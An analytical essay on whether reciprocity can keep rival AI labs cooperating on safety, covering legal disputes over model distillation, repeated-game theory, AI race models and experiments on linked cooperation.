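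In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of a system that is off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers therefore breaks the contract but probably not the hacking law. Sokhansanj argues that this may change if the lab cuts the customer off and the customer returns under a false identity. He points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used other people's credentials to get past the login on a public state website. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a customer with a fake account the same way, because the defendants in *Cuomo* took protected records, while the customer receives answers that the lab sells to the public.

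That leaves breach of contract, a claim the labs may also lose. Federal copyright law can override, or "preempt", a state-law claim that would recreate copyright where Congress gave none. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that copyright law preempted the claim. Henderson and Lemley think a lab is in almost exactly the same position when a rival trains on its outputs.

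Judge Alsup reached a similar result in 2024, a year before he ruled on Anthropic's use of books. He dismissed claims by X, the social media company, against a business that scraped and sold X users' public posts, because X was trying to set up a private copyright system. Other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which held that copyright law does not preempt a simple contract between two parties. A competitor clause might therefore be enforceable in Chicago but not in New York.

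The labs may not want the courts to decide whether terms of use are enforceable. If a judge enforced OpenAI's terms against a distiller, website owners could use the ruling against OpenAI. Henderson and Lemley think that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably better off if most contractual limits on scraping fail, and suggest that this may explain why Google had not acted against the companies that scrape YouTube. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its model's terms, although some had suspended accounts. Legal costs could also explain some of this restraint, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that these costs would deter companies of this size.

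### US rivals and Chinese labs

xAI is the obvious comparison for the Chinese labs, because Musk admitted that it had distilled OpenAI's models. He also testified that AI companies generally distil one another. A 2023 news report alleged that a prominent researcher had resigned from Google because the company trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which Google denied.

The US government has aimed its response at foreign companies. In his April memo, Kratsios promised to share information with US labs about foreign actors' distillation attempts, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. In their September advisory, the security agencies covered only companies based in China and called their tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The institute's paper on distillation attacks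 proposes going further, through sanctions and the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. US labs do act against each other, as Anthropic did when it closed OpenAI's account in 2025, but losing an account is a far lighter penalty than sanctions or blacklisting.

Whether this is unequal treatment of the same act depends on what xAI did. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges may be close to the ordinary practice that Musk described. Musk's admission does not establish whether xAI used accounts in its own name. If it did, DeepSeek's alleged use of false accounts is a fair reason to treat DeepSeek more harshly. If xAI also disguised itself, the remaining difference is mostly nationality. The claim of unequal treatment is weaker for MiniMax, because its 13 million exchanges are harder to describe as routine.

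The government may also be inconsistent. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that the department called Judge Chhabria's reasoning about market harm in the Meta case "deeply flawed". About a week later, the security agencies condemned Chinese labs for training on US models' outputs. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that Washington cannot consistently hold both positions.

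The two positions are compatible in principle, since one concerns copyright and the other concerns covert access. But officials cited national security for both. The Justice Department warned that a duty to license training data would give an advantage to foreign adversaries who have no such duty. If the underlying rule is that US labs should have whatever data they need and Chinese labs should not, it does not apply equally to everyone.

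A better version of the security argument is that a country may deny powerful AI to companies likely to pass it to a hostile military. Anthropic argues along these lines, warning that foreign labs can feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that distillation undermines US controls on the export of advanced chips. The rule is general, so US labs would have to accept it when Beijing applied it to them. According to Axios, Kratsios also objected that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That is a much weaker reason to treat distillation as a security threat than the risk of bioweapons.

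The argument also depends on how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities, which nobody has established. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study this and whether models that anyone can download already provide the same help. The War on the Rocks article predicts that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. Even a modest delay might justify blocking Chinese labs' access and sharing information about their proxy networks, but it would not justify calling Moonshot's distillation theft while accepting xAI's as standard practice.

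## When does reciprocity keep rivals cooperating?

Reciprocity keeps rivals cooperating when each lab expects to lose more from later retaliation than it would gain by cheating now. Retaliation is possible only if the labs deal with each other repeatedly.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two labs agree that every few months they will send each other a full account of the dangerous flaws they have found in their models. A lab cooperates by sending its account and defects by holding it back while reading the other's. The table shows what a lab gains from each outcome, using the usual numbers from game theory.

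| | The other lab cooperates | The other lab defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab cooperates** | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the "sucker's" payoff) |
| **The lab defects** | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

In a single round of this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by defecting whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

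In theory, reciprocity does not keep two labs cooperating if they know how many rounds they will play. Both will defect in the last round, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. People seem to be less rational than the argument requires.

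Labs rarely know which of their dealings will be the last, so an open-ended game fits them better. Let δ be the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the next round counts against the present one. Suppose each lab cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a strategy known as a grim trigger. A lab that always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A lab that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

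3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. A lab facing it could alternate between defecting and cooperating, and would get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Over each pair of rounds it compares 5 + 0δ with the 3 + 3δ it would get from steady cooperation, so cooperating is at least as good only if

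δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

The milder punishment works only on more patient labs.

Even very patient labs may fail to cooperate. If each expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone, whatever the discount factor. A high discount factor makes cooperation possible, but whether it happens depends on what the labs expect of each other.

### A race that may end

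A lower chance of another round has the same effect as impatience. If a lab values the next round at 0.9 of the present one but sees only a 0.5 chance of it happening, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. That is below 0.5, so even the threat of permanent punishment doesn't deter it from defecting. The chance of another round would have to be at least 56% for a grim trigger to work, and 74% for tit-for-tat.

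A lab might see such a low chance if it thinks one company will soon win the AI race for good, because the winner would no longer need its rivals' cooperation or fear their retaliation. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game. They also describe a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody reaches a finishing line. Reciprocity is much more likely to work in that kind of race.

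Cooperation can fail even when the end of the interaction is far off. If both labs can foresee a stage at which another round becomes too unlikely to make cooperation worthwhile, they will expect defection then, which gives them a reason to defect in the round before, and so on back to the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reasoning requires each lab to calculate the same stage, believe that the other has done so too, and believe that the other expects this of it. Labs that disagree about when anyone could gain a decisive lead may therefore find it easier to cooperate than labs that agree on a date.

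Cooperation also depends on the length of a round, which is the time a lab needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose a lab discounts the future by 3% a month. If its rival would need a year to do so, the lab's discount factor per round is about 0.69, just high enough for tit-for-tat to work. If the rival would need two years, the factor is about 0.48, too low even for a grim trigger.

### Mistakes and uncertain breaches

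In the example so far, each lab has seen exactly what the other did, and neither has made a mistake. Askell and colleagues warn that real companies could breach an agreement unintentionally, and that if the agreement is vague, it may be unclear what counts as a breach.

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one lab fails to send its account by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates in turn, and the two alternate defecting. Another mistake may restore cooperation or start a spell in which both defect. Over a long game, all four outcomes come up equally often, so each lab averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3, the same as if both had decided by tossing a coin. Making mistakes rarer delays this decline but doesn't prevent it.

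The remedy is to forgive some defections at random. A lab that defects once gains 2 immediately, then loses 3 in the next round if its rival retaliates. If the rival forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − g). For very patient labs, this equals the gain when g is one third. That is the most a rival can forgive without making it profitable to cheat, and forgiving less gives up cooperation needlessly. The encyclopedia's figure is 25%, but the formula it quotes, which Molander published in 1985, gives one third for these payoffs. When mistakes are rare, two labs that forgive at this rate get close to the full cooperative payoff of 3. The limit is lower for less patient labs, at about 26% with a discount factor of 0.9.

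A lab that breaks the agreement by mistake can also atone by accepting one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. This suits companies better than forgiving at random, since a lab can explain what went wrong. It works only if the lab realises that it broke the agreement.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when labs cannot tell whether anyone has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members agree to limit production but cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which may be low because a member cheated or because demand was weak. The firms can still sustain the cartel if they all compete freely for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a certain level, then cooperate again. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it, but price wars still break out whenever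 demand is weak enough. The firms have to go through with them because cheating would be profitable if they excused every low price.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, and a public warning sign, such as a leaked document, appears in 10% of rounds when both labs comply and in 80% when one cheats. With a discount factor of 0.9, having both labs defect for two rounds after each warning is enough to deter cheating. Each lab's discounted average payoff is then about 2.7 per round. Permanent punishment would also deter cheating, but the average would fall to about 2.1 because a false alarm would eventually end cooperation for good. Short punishments are therefore better when the evidence is poor, provided that they still deter cheating.

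Unlike the members of a cartel, who all see the same price, labs often hold different evidence. Only Anthropic has the logs behind its accusations of distillation, for example. If one lab retaliates for a breach that the other knows nothing about, the other may see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched each program against all the others. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 programs in the first tournament, scored the most points. The eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places. Tit-for-tat won again in the second tournament, in a field of 63, although the entrants had seen the earlier results. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: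 it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives and it is easy to understand.

Later work confirmed tit-for-tat's victory but cast doubt on how far it generalises. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. The field suited it because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with it, and the programs cooperated 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed 1% of moves at random, a different program won and tit-for-tat fell out of the top nine. In another test with 176 strategies, tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions, according to *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

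Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, objected to the tournament format. They split the entrants of the first tournament into three groups and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won in only 11% of the 756,756 possible groupings. They also counted the individual matches each program won. Tit-for-tat came last with none, because it can never outscore its opponent without defecting more often, which it never does.

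Tit-for-tat earns a good total by letting its partners do at least as well as itself, so it offers little to an AI lab that wants to finish first. Askell and colleagues regard an unwarranted focus on relative gains as a misconception that people should correct. That is right if several labs can prosper side by side, but not if the leader takes nearly everything.

Some of Axelrod's advice still holds. The eight programs that never defected first won 99.7% of Rapoport and colleagues' two-stage tournaments, and the best strategies in Knight and colleagues' largest tournament, with 272 entrants, cooperated readily with one another. But those strategies also exploited weak opponents, and many were complex and produced by machine learning. No strategy is best against every set of opponents, so a lab cannot learn from the tournaments how to treat its own few rivals.

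### The five factors

The five factors that Askell and colleagues identify can all be read as changes to this game.

Trust matters because two patient labs could settle into either cooperation or defection. Suppose a lab has to choose between playing a grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks its rival will do one or the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the grim trigger has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival also plays it exceeds about 6%. With a discount factor of 0.6, the chance has to exceed 50%. Labs that expect a long future together can therefore start cooperating with very little trust, because a lab loses relatively little by risking one bad round to find out what its rival is like.

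That changes if one bad round could be ruinous, which is why Askell and colleagues want low exposure, meaning small losses for a lab that cooperates alone. If the sucker's payoff is −20 instead of 0, the trust required at a discount factor of 0.9 rises from 6% to 57%. But low exposure has a drawback that their single-round framework does not show. Tit-for-tat punishes a lab that cheats by making it cooperate alone for a round before mutual cooperation resumes. Raising the sucker's payoff from 0 to 0.5 makes it safer to start cooperating, but it also makes this punishment milder, so the discount factor that tit-for-tat requires rises from 0.67 to 0.8.

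Cooperation is easier to sustain when rivals gain more from it. If mutual cooperation is worth 4 instead of 3, a grim trigger can sustain it with a discount factor as low as 0.25. Customers who pay more for safe products can raise the value of cooperation in this way.

Cooperation is also easier to sustain when cheating brings less advantage. If the temptation falls from 5 to 4, the required discount factor falls to about 0.33. Regulation and liability reduce the temptation by making it expensive to neglect safety. Askell and colleagues compare two cases of industry self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects US nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator backs the institute and can impose sanctions. Reciprocity may therefore work best when outside penalties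 also discourage cheating.

The remaining factor is a large shared downside. The worse the outcome if every lab defects, the more each lab has to fear from a breakdown. But a threat to cause a disaster is hard to believe if the lab making it would suffer too, so a rival may reasonably doubt that a lab would answer a breach by abandoning its own precautions. Withholding information or access is a more credible response because it harms the lab doing it less.

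### Models of an AI race

The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out the race between labs, in which a lab's current position depends on how fast it moved earlier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a single prize and no second round. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

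If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of x in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ/(e × n),

or full safety if the result exceeds 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ = 1, and compares it with the chance when every team knows every other team's capability.

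| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody's capability is known | Disaster if everyone's capability is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in this table. If capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win. Knowing everyone's capability adds to the danger because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

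The percentages depend on invented values, so they are not forecasts. But the model does show what happens without reciprocity, because the teams choose only once and cannot reward or punish each other. Trust can still help by lowering enmity, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reintroduces retaliation by letting two firms adjust their speed of development at any moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

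The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing is too profitable and not dangerous enough.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing at every stage is not. A leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

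With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms are in much the same position as patient players of the prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A grim trigger can sustain pacing there, since each firm knows that a breach would start a permanent race. Faster safety research also helps, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth.

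Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a firm sees its rival's new models only after a delay. A firm that cheats can then race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival's later retaliation cannot remove. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the labs, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

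This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But in their model each lab decides only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives it a reason to take more risk. When the race continues and labs can change speed, the same knowledge lets them detect cheating and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on strong assumptions: the firms know where the safety threshold lies, safety advances at the same speed whatever they do, and development costs nothing. Real labs disagree about how dangerous their models are, so two labs could place themselves on different sides of a boundary.

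Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), deals more directly with trust. It assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay, and that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. The danger is high enough that each would stop if it knew that the other would. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. At moderate trust, faster detection can keep firms from stopping at once, because a firm may prefer to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

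This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that a loss of trust can end cooperation on safety. But trust here means only confidence that a rival would stop when stopping is in its interest, and a dispute over data may not affect that confidence.

Researchers have also turned such races into games for people and AI models to play. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from Domingos and Han, two companies choose in each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. A company that has developed unsafely may then lose everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses companies that make the same choice in every round. Mutual safe development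 is stable only if constant unsafe development carries at least a 52% risk of losing everything, while mutual unsafe development is stable up to a risk of 92%. Between these levels either outcome can last, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. The main experimental finding was that falling behind drives unsafe choices. This suggests that a threat of retaliation may have the least effect on a lab that already thinks it is losing.

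### Several unequal labs

Most of these models have two players, often equal ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes that the real race may include many companies and smaller states.

An agreement that needs every lab to comply becomes more fragile as more labs join. Suppose a lab thinks each of five rivals has a 95% chance of keeping to a pause, independently of the others. The chance that all five will do so is about 77%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed. However, Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that if every firm sees immediately when another stops, firms can still halt at the same point regardless of how many there are, because each knows that the rest will respond.

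In a larger group, it is also harder to punish only the lab that cheats. Labs that exchange information about dangerous flaws can cut off a cheater and keep sharing with the rest. But if they have all agreed to pause, the obvious response to cheating is to resume development, which also harms every lab that kept its word. Reciprocity is therefore better suited to sharing information than to a joint pause, unless the labs can find a way to penalize only the cheater.

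When one lab is ahead, the labs have different incentives to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a leading and a lagging country, where a country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by a fixed factor. Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both pause, and the laggard can exactly cancel that lead by racing alone. The laggard's chance then rises from 27% to 50% if only it races, while the leader's rises from 73% to 88% if only it races. The laggard therefore gains more by cheating than the leader does, and the leader loses more if its rival cheats.

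A leader may also have to give up its lead before an agreement can begin. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down or waits. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. Distillation could complicate this by letting followers catch up without the leader's consent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose rivals can see its capability cuts safety as the gap narrows, so copying that narrows the gap could make the race more dangerous even if nobody resented it.

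Transfers between labs could offset some of this inequality. Askell and colleagues note that when cooperation creates more value in total but leaves one party worse off, the parties are more likely to cooperate if they can redistribute the gains. In return for restraint, a leading lab could offer a follower money, access to its safety research, or even permission to train on its models' outputs.

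## How could a dispute over data weaken cooperation on safety?

A dispute over data could weaken cooperation on safety in four ways. A lab might take a rival's conduct over data as a sign that the rival will also break its word on safety. If the labs have been enforcing a safety agreement by threatening to end cooperation on data, they might lose that threat because the dispute has already ended that cooperation. They might disagree about who broke a rule first, so that each sees the other's retaliation as an attack. Or one lab might resent the other's hypocrisy so much that it refuses to cooperate even when it would benefit from doing so.

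### Inference about character

Suppose a lab is 70% sure that a rival is reliable, meaning that the rival would keep a safety agreement even when breaking it would pay. The lab then learns that the rival has distilled a competitor's model through fake accounts. It thinks that 20% of reliable companies would do this and 60% of unreliable ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, its confidence in the rival falls to

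(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 44%.

The effect of this drop in confidence depends on how much confidence the agreement requires. In the earlier example, sharing information requires at least 33% and a joint pause requires 90%, so the drop changes neither decision. But it would end an agreement that requires 50% or 60%, as an agreement to test each other's unreleased models might.

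The result depends only on the ratio between the rates at which reliable and unreliable companies commit the breach. If the rates were equal, the lab's confidence would stay at 70%. Scraping the web is close to this case, because most large labs have done it. The lab can also learn from restraint. If a rival had the chance to use fake accounts and didn't, the lab's confidence in it would rise to about 82%.

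In practice, a lab often has only an accusation as evidence. Suppose competitors would accuse 90% of the companies that used fake accounts and 30% of those that did not. An accusation alone would lower the lab's confidence in a company to about 60%. Kept safety promises can outweigh a breach. If reliable companies keep a given safety promise 95% of the time and unreliable ones 60%, three kept promises would raise the lab's confidence from 44% after the breach to about 76%, which is higher than before the breach.

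These calculations depend on the assumption that how a lab behaves over data predicts how it will behave over safety, which may be false. For instance, a lab that had openly called distillation acceptable would not break its word by doing it. Askell and colleagues make the related point that what companies reveal about their intentions and actions can affect whether others cooperate with them.

Experiments give only limited support for inferring character from conduct in another setting. *Coordination and Cooperation*, a 2025 working paper, notes that researchers have had little success in finding personal characteristics that predict who will cooperate in repeated games. Its own experiment included a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating together but a player who cooperates alone does badly. People who took the risk of cooperating in the stag hunt were, however,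 significantly more likely to cooperate in a repeated game as well. The paper attributes this to their being less troubled by uncertainty about what a partner will do. So conduct in one setting can predict conduct in another, but this experiment measured willingness to take a risk on a partner, which is different from honesty. A lab's readiness to join earlier safety projects may therefore be a better guide to whether it will cooperate on safety than its record on data.

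### Linkage

Linkage means making cooperation in one area depend on conduct in another. It could end a safety agreement even if no lab thought worse of its rival.

The idea comes from the study of cartels. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows when companies that compete in several markets can collude more than companies that compete in one. If the threat of retaliation in one market is stronger than necessary to prevent cheating there, the companies can use the excess to deter cheating in another.

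Suppose two labs have agreed not to distil each other's models and to warn each other about dangerous flaws. Cheating on data gains a lab 1 now, and cheating on safety gains it 4. Either kind of cheating brings a loss of 2 in every later round, because the other lab stops cooperating. If each lab has a discount factor of 0.6, those later losses are worth 2 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 3 today.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Later losses, valued today | Does it hold? |
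|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Safety alone | 4 | 3 | No |
| Data and safety, linked | 5 | 6 | Yes |

When the two agreements are linked, each lab threatens to end both if the other breaks either. A lab that cheats would then do best to break both at once, but it would still lose more than it gained. The net loss from breaking the data agreement is 2, which outweighs the net gain of 1 from breaking the safety agreement.

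Suppose the labs have a dispute over data and begin to distil each other's models freely. They can no longer protect the safety agreement by threatening to end cooperation on data, because that cooperation has already ended. Each lab now gains 4 by breaking the safety agreement and loses only 3, so that agreement collapses too. In this example, and at this level of patience, cooperation on safety requires cooperation on data.

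With different numbers, linking the two agreements undermines the one on safety. Suppose distillation has become so lucrative that cheating on data brings a gain of 5, while cheating on safety brings only 2. The safety agreement now holds on its own, but the data agreement cannot. If the labs link them, a lab that cheats on both gains 7 and loses 6, so both agreements fail. If the labs keep them separate, only the data agreement fails. *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) derives this result in general form and notes that a casual reader of the literature could miss it.

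In general, an agreement holds only if the labs' discount factor is at least g/(g + l), where g is the gain from cheating and l is the loss in each later round. In the table's example, the minimum is 0.33 for data, 0.67 for safety and 0.56 for the two linked together. Linking them therefore helps only labs with a discount factor between 0.56 and 0.67. More patient labs don't need the link, and for labs between 0.33 and 0.56 it makes a data agreement fail that would have held on its own.

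Uncertainty about who has cheated makes linkage more dangerous. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives a simple example in which two companies collude in two markets, and each market has a one in four chance of a slump that looks like cheating. The companies respond to any slump by ending collusion for good.

| | Collusion survives in both | In one | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
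| Markets kept separate | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Markets linked | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

Linking the markets leaves the chance of full success unchanged and makes total failure seven times as likely. Thomas admits these strategies are too simple, and companies that punished for a limited time would do better. But the same danger applies to AI labs, which can rarely be sure who has distilled their models. If labs made cooperation on safety depend on compliance with data-use norms, a false alarm about distillation could stop them from exchanging safety warnings.

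Linkage also requires that the labs already have a working bargain over data. Competitor clauses restrict the customer but not the lab that writes them, so there may be little mutual restraint over data for a dispute to undo.

### Experiments with two games at once

Montez and colleagues also tested whether people link games as the theory predicts. They had 436 students in Lausanne play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas side by side. In both games, mutual cooperation earned each player 135 points, mutual defection earned each 60, and cooperating with a defector earned 45. Defecting against a cooperator earned 216 points in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one. Some students played both games with the same partner, while others had a different partner in each. The first three rounds were guaranteed, and after that the chance of another round was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

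The 50% groups provided the main test. Cooperation in the hard game requires a discount factor of about 0.52 when the game is played alone, but only 0.38 when the two games are linked. Students who played both games with a single partner should therefore have been able to cooperate in the hard game when the others could not, but they did not cooperate significantly more in these groups or any others.

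However, the students did link the games. Some students in the 50% groups had cooperated in both games and met defection in one. Those with a single partner responded by defecting in both games 25% of the time, compared with 15% for those with two partners. Students with a single partner were also more likely to keep cooperating in both, at 30% compared with 17%. Students with two partners mostly kept the games separate.

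A second experiment, with 128 new students and a 50% chance of another round, tested linkage under more favorable conditions. Students played the hard game first and saw the result before they played the easy one, so they could punish cheating immediately. Overall cooperation was 60% with one partner and 57% with two, again not a significant difference, but the cooperation was distributed differently.

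| Mutual cooperation in | Games at the same time, one partner | Same time, two partners | Games in sequence, one partner | In sequence, two partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| The hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| The easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Students with one partner were more likely than students with two to succeed in both games or fail in both. When students played the games at the same time, these two outcomes made up 82% of rounds for those with one partner and 67% for those with two. When they played one game after the other, the figures were 90% and 63%.

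Suppose that, for labs, warning each other about dangerous flaws is the easy game and restraint over data is the hard one. Totaled across the rows, mutual cooperation in the easy game was about as common when students played both games with one partner as when they had a different partner for each (41% and 40% in the first experiment, 48% and 52% in the second). Sharing a partner made cooperation in the easy game depend more on the hard game, but did not clearly make it less common on average. This is evidence that both disputes and successful cooperation can spread from one issue to the other.

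A later experiment by the same team was less encouraging. Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (*Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, 2025) paired a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt. Playing both games with the same partner could reduce cooperation in each, and it lowered payoffs. Many players punished only in the game where the breach had happened, which was too mild to deter cheating. Others occasionally punished in both, which was enough to disrupt the game that had been going well. Safety may resemble a stag hunt if each lab wants to take precautions as long as its rivals do, so this result deserves at least as much weight as the earlier one.

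Previous experiments on companies that meet in several markets have had mixed results. In the review by Montez and colleagues, five studies found some evidence that this contact increases cooperation, one found no effect and one found that it reduced cooperation. Most did not end their games at random, so players may not have faced the open-ended future that the theory assumes.

### Disagreement over who broke the rule

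Retaliation deters cheating only if other labs can tell the two apart. This is hardest when a third lab has to judge between two others. Theorists study the problem as indirect reciprocity, in which people cooperate with those who have a good reputation, including those who have never helped them.

If anyone who refuses to cooperate gets a bad reputation, a lab that punishes a cheat by refusing to cooperate will look like a cheat itself, so no lab will want to punish. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed a solution he called standing. A player loses good standing by refusing to cooperate with someone in good standing, but keeps it after refusing someone who is not, so justified punishment doesn't harm the punisher's reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched thousands of possible rules for judging others and acting on those judgements, and found eight that sustained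 a high level of cooperation. All eight excuse a player in good standing who refuses to help one in bad standing.

To apply such rules, observers have to know what led to a refusal. In *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) studied populations in which a player's record shows the player's own actions but not their partners'. With such records, a lab that cut off a cheat would look the same as one that cut off an honest partner.

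Labs may also judge the same history by different rules. Suppose lab A pays for an account with lab B and trains on the answers B's model gives. B considers this a breach and stops sending A its safety warnings. A regards such distillation as normal practice, so it concludes that B has broken the safety agreement for no reason, and it retaliates. Lab C now has to decide which of them is in bad standing, and whichever one it cuts off will think C has behaved badly too.

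Christian Hilbe and colleagues modelled the spread of such disagreements in 2018. In their model, players formed private opinions of one another and sometimes misperceived what had happened. Two players who disagreed about a third would also interpret its next action differently, so a single disagreement could grow. Under these conditions, most of Ohtsuki and Iwasa's eight rules were no longer stable, and cooperation could fall considerably even where one of them became established. The disagreements in the model begin with a mistake, but labs with different rules about data would disagree even if they saw everything correctly.

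Experiments confirm that disagreement over rules makes punishment more likely to escalate. In a public-goods game, group members decide how much to pay into a common fund. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each member does better by keeping the money. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave members different benefits from the fund, so that some might reasonably think everyone should pay the same and others that those who benefit most should pay most. Punished players in these groups were much more likely to punish back and start a feud than punished players in groups without this conflict.

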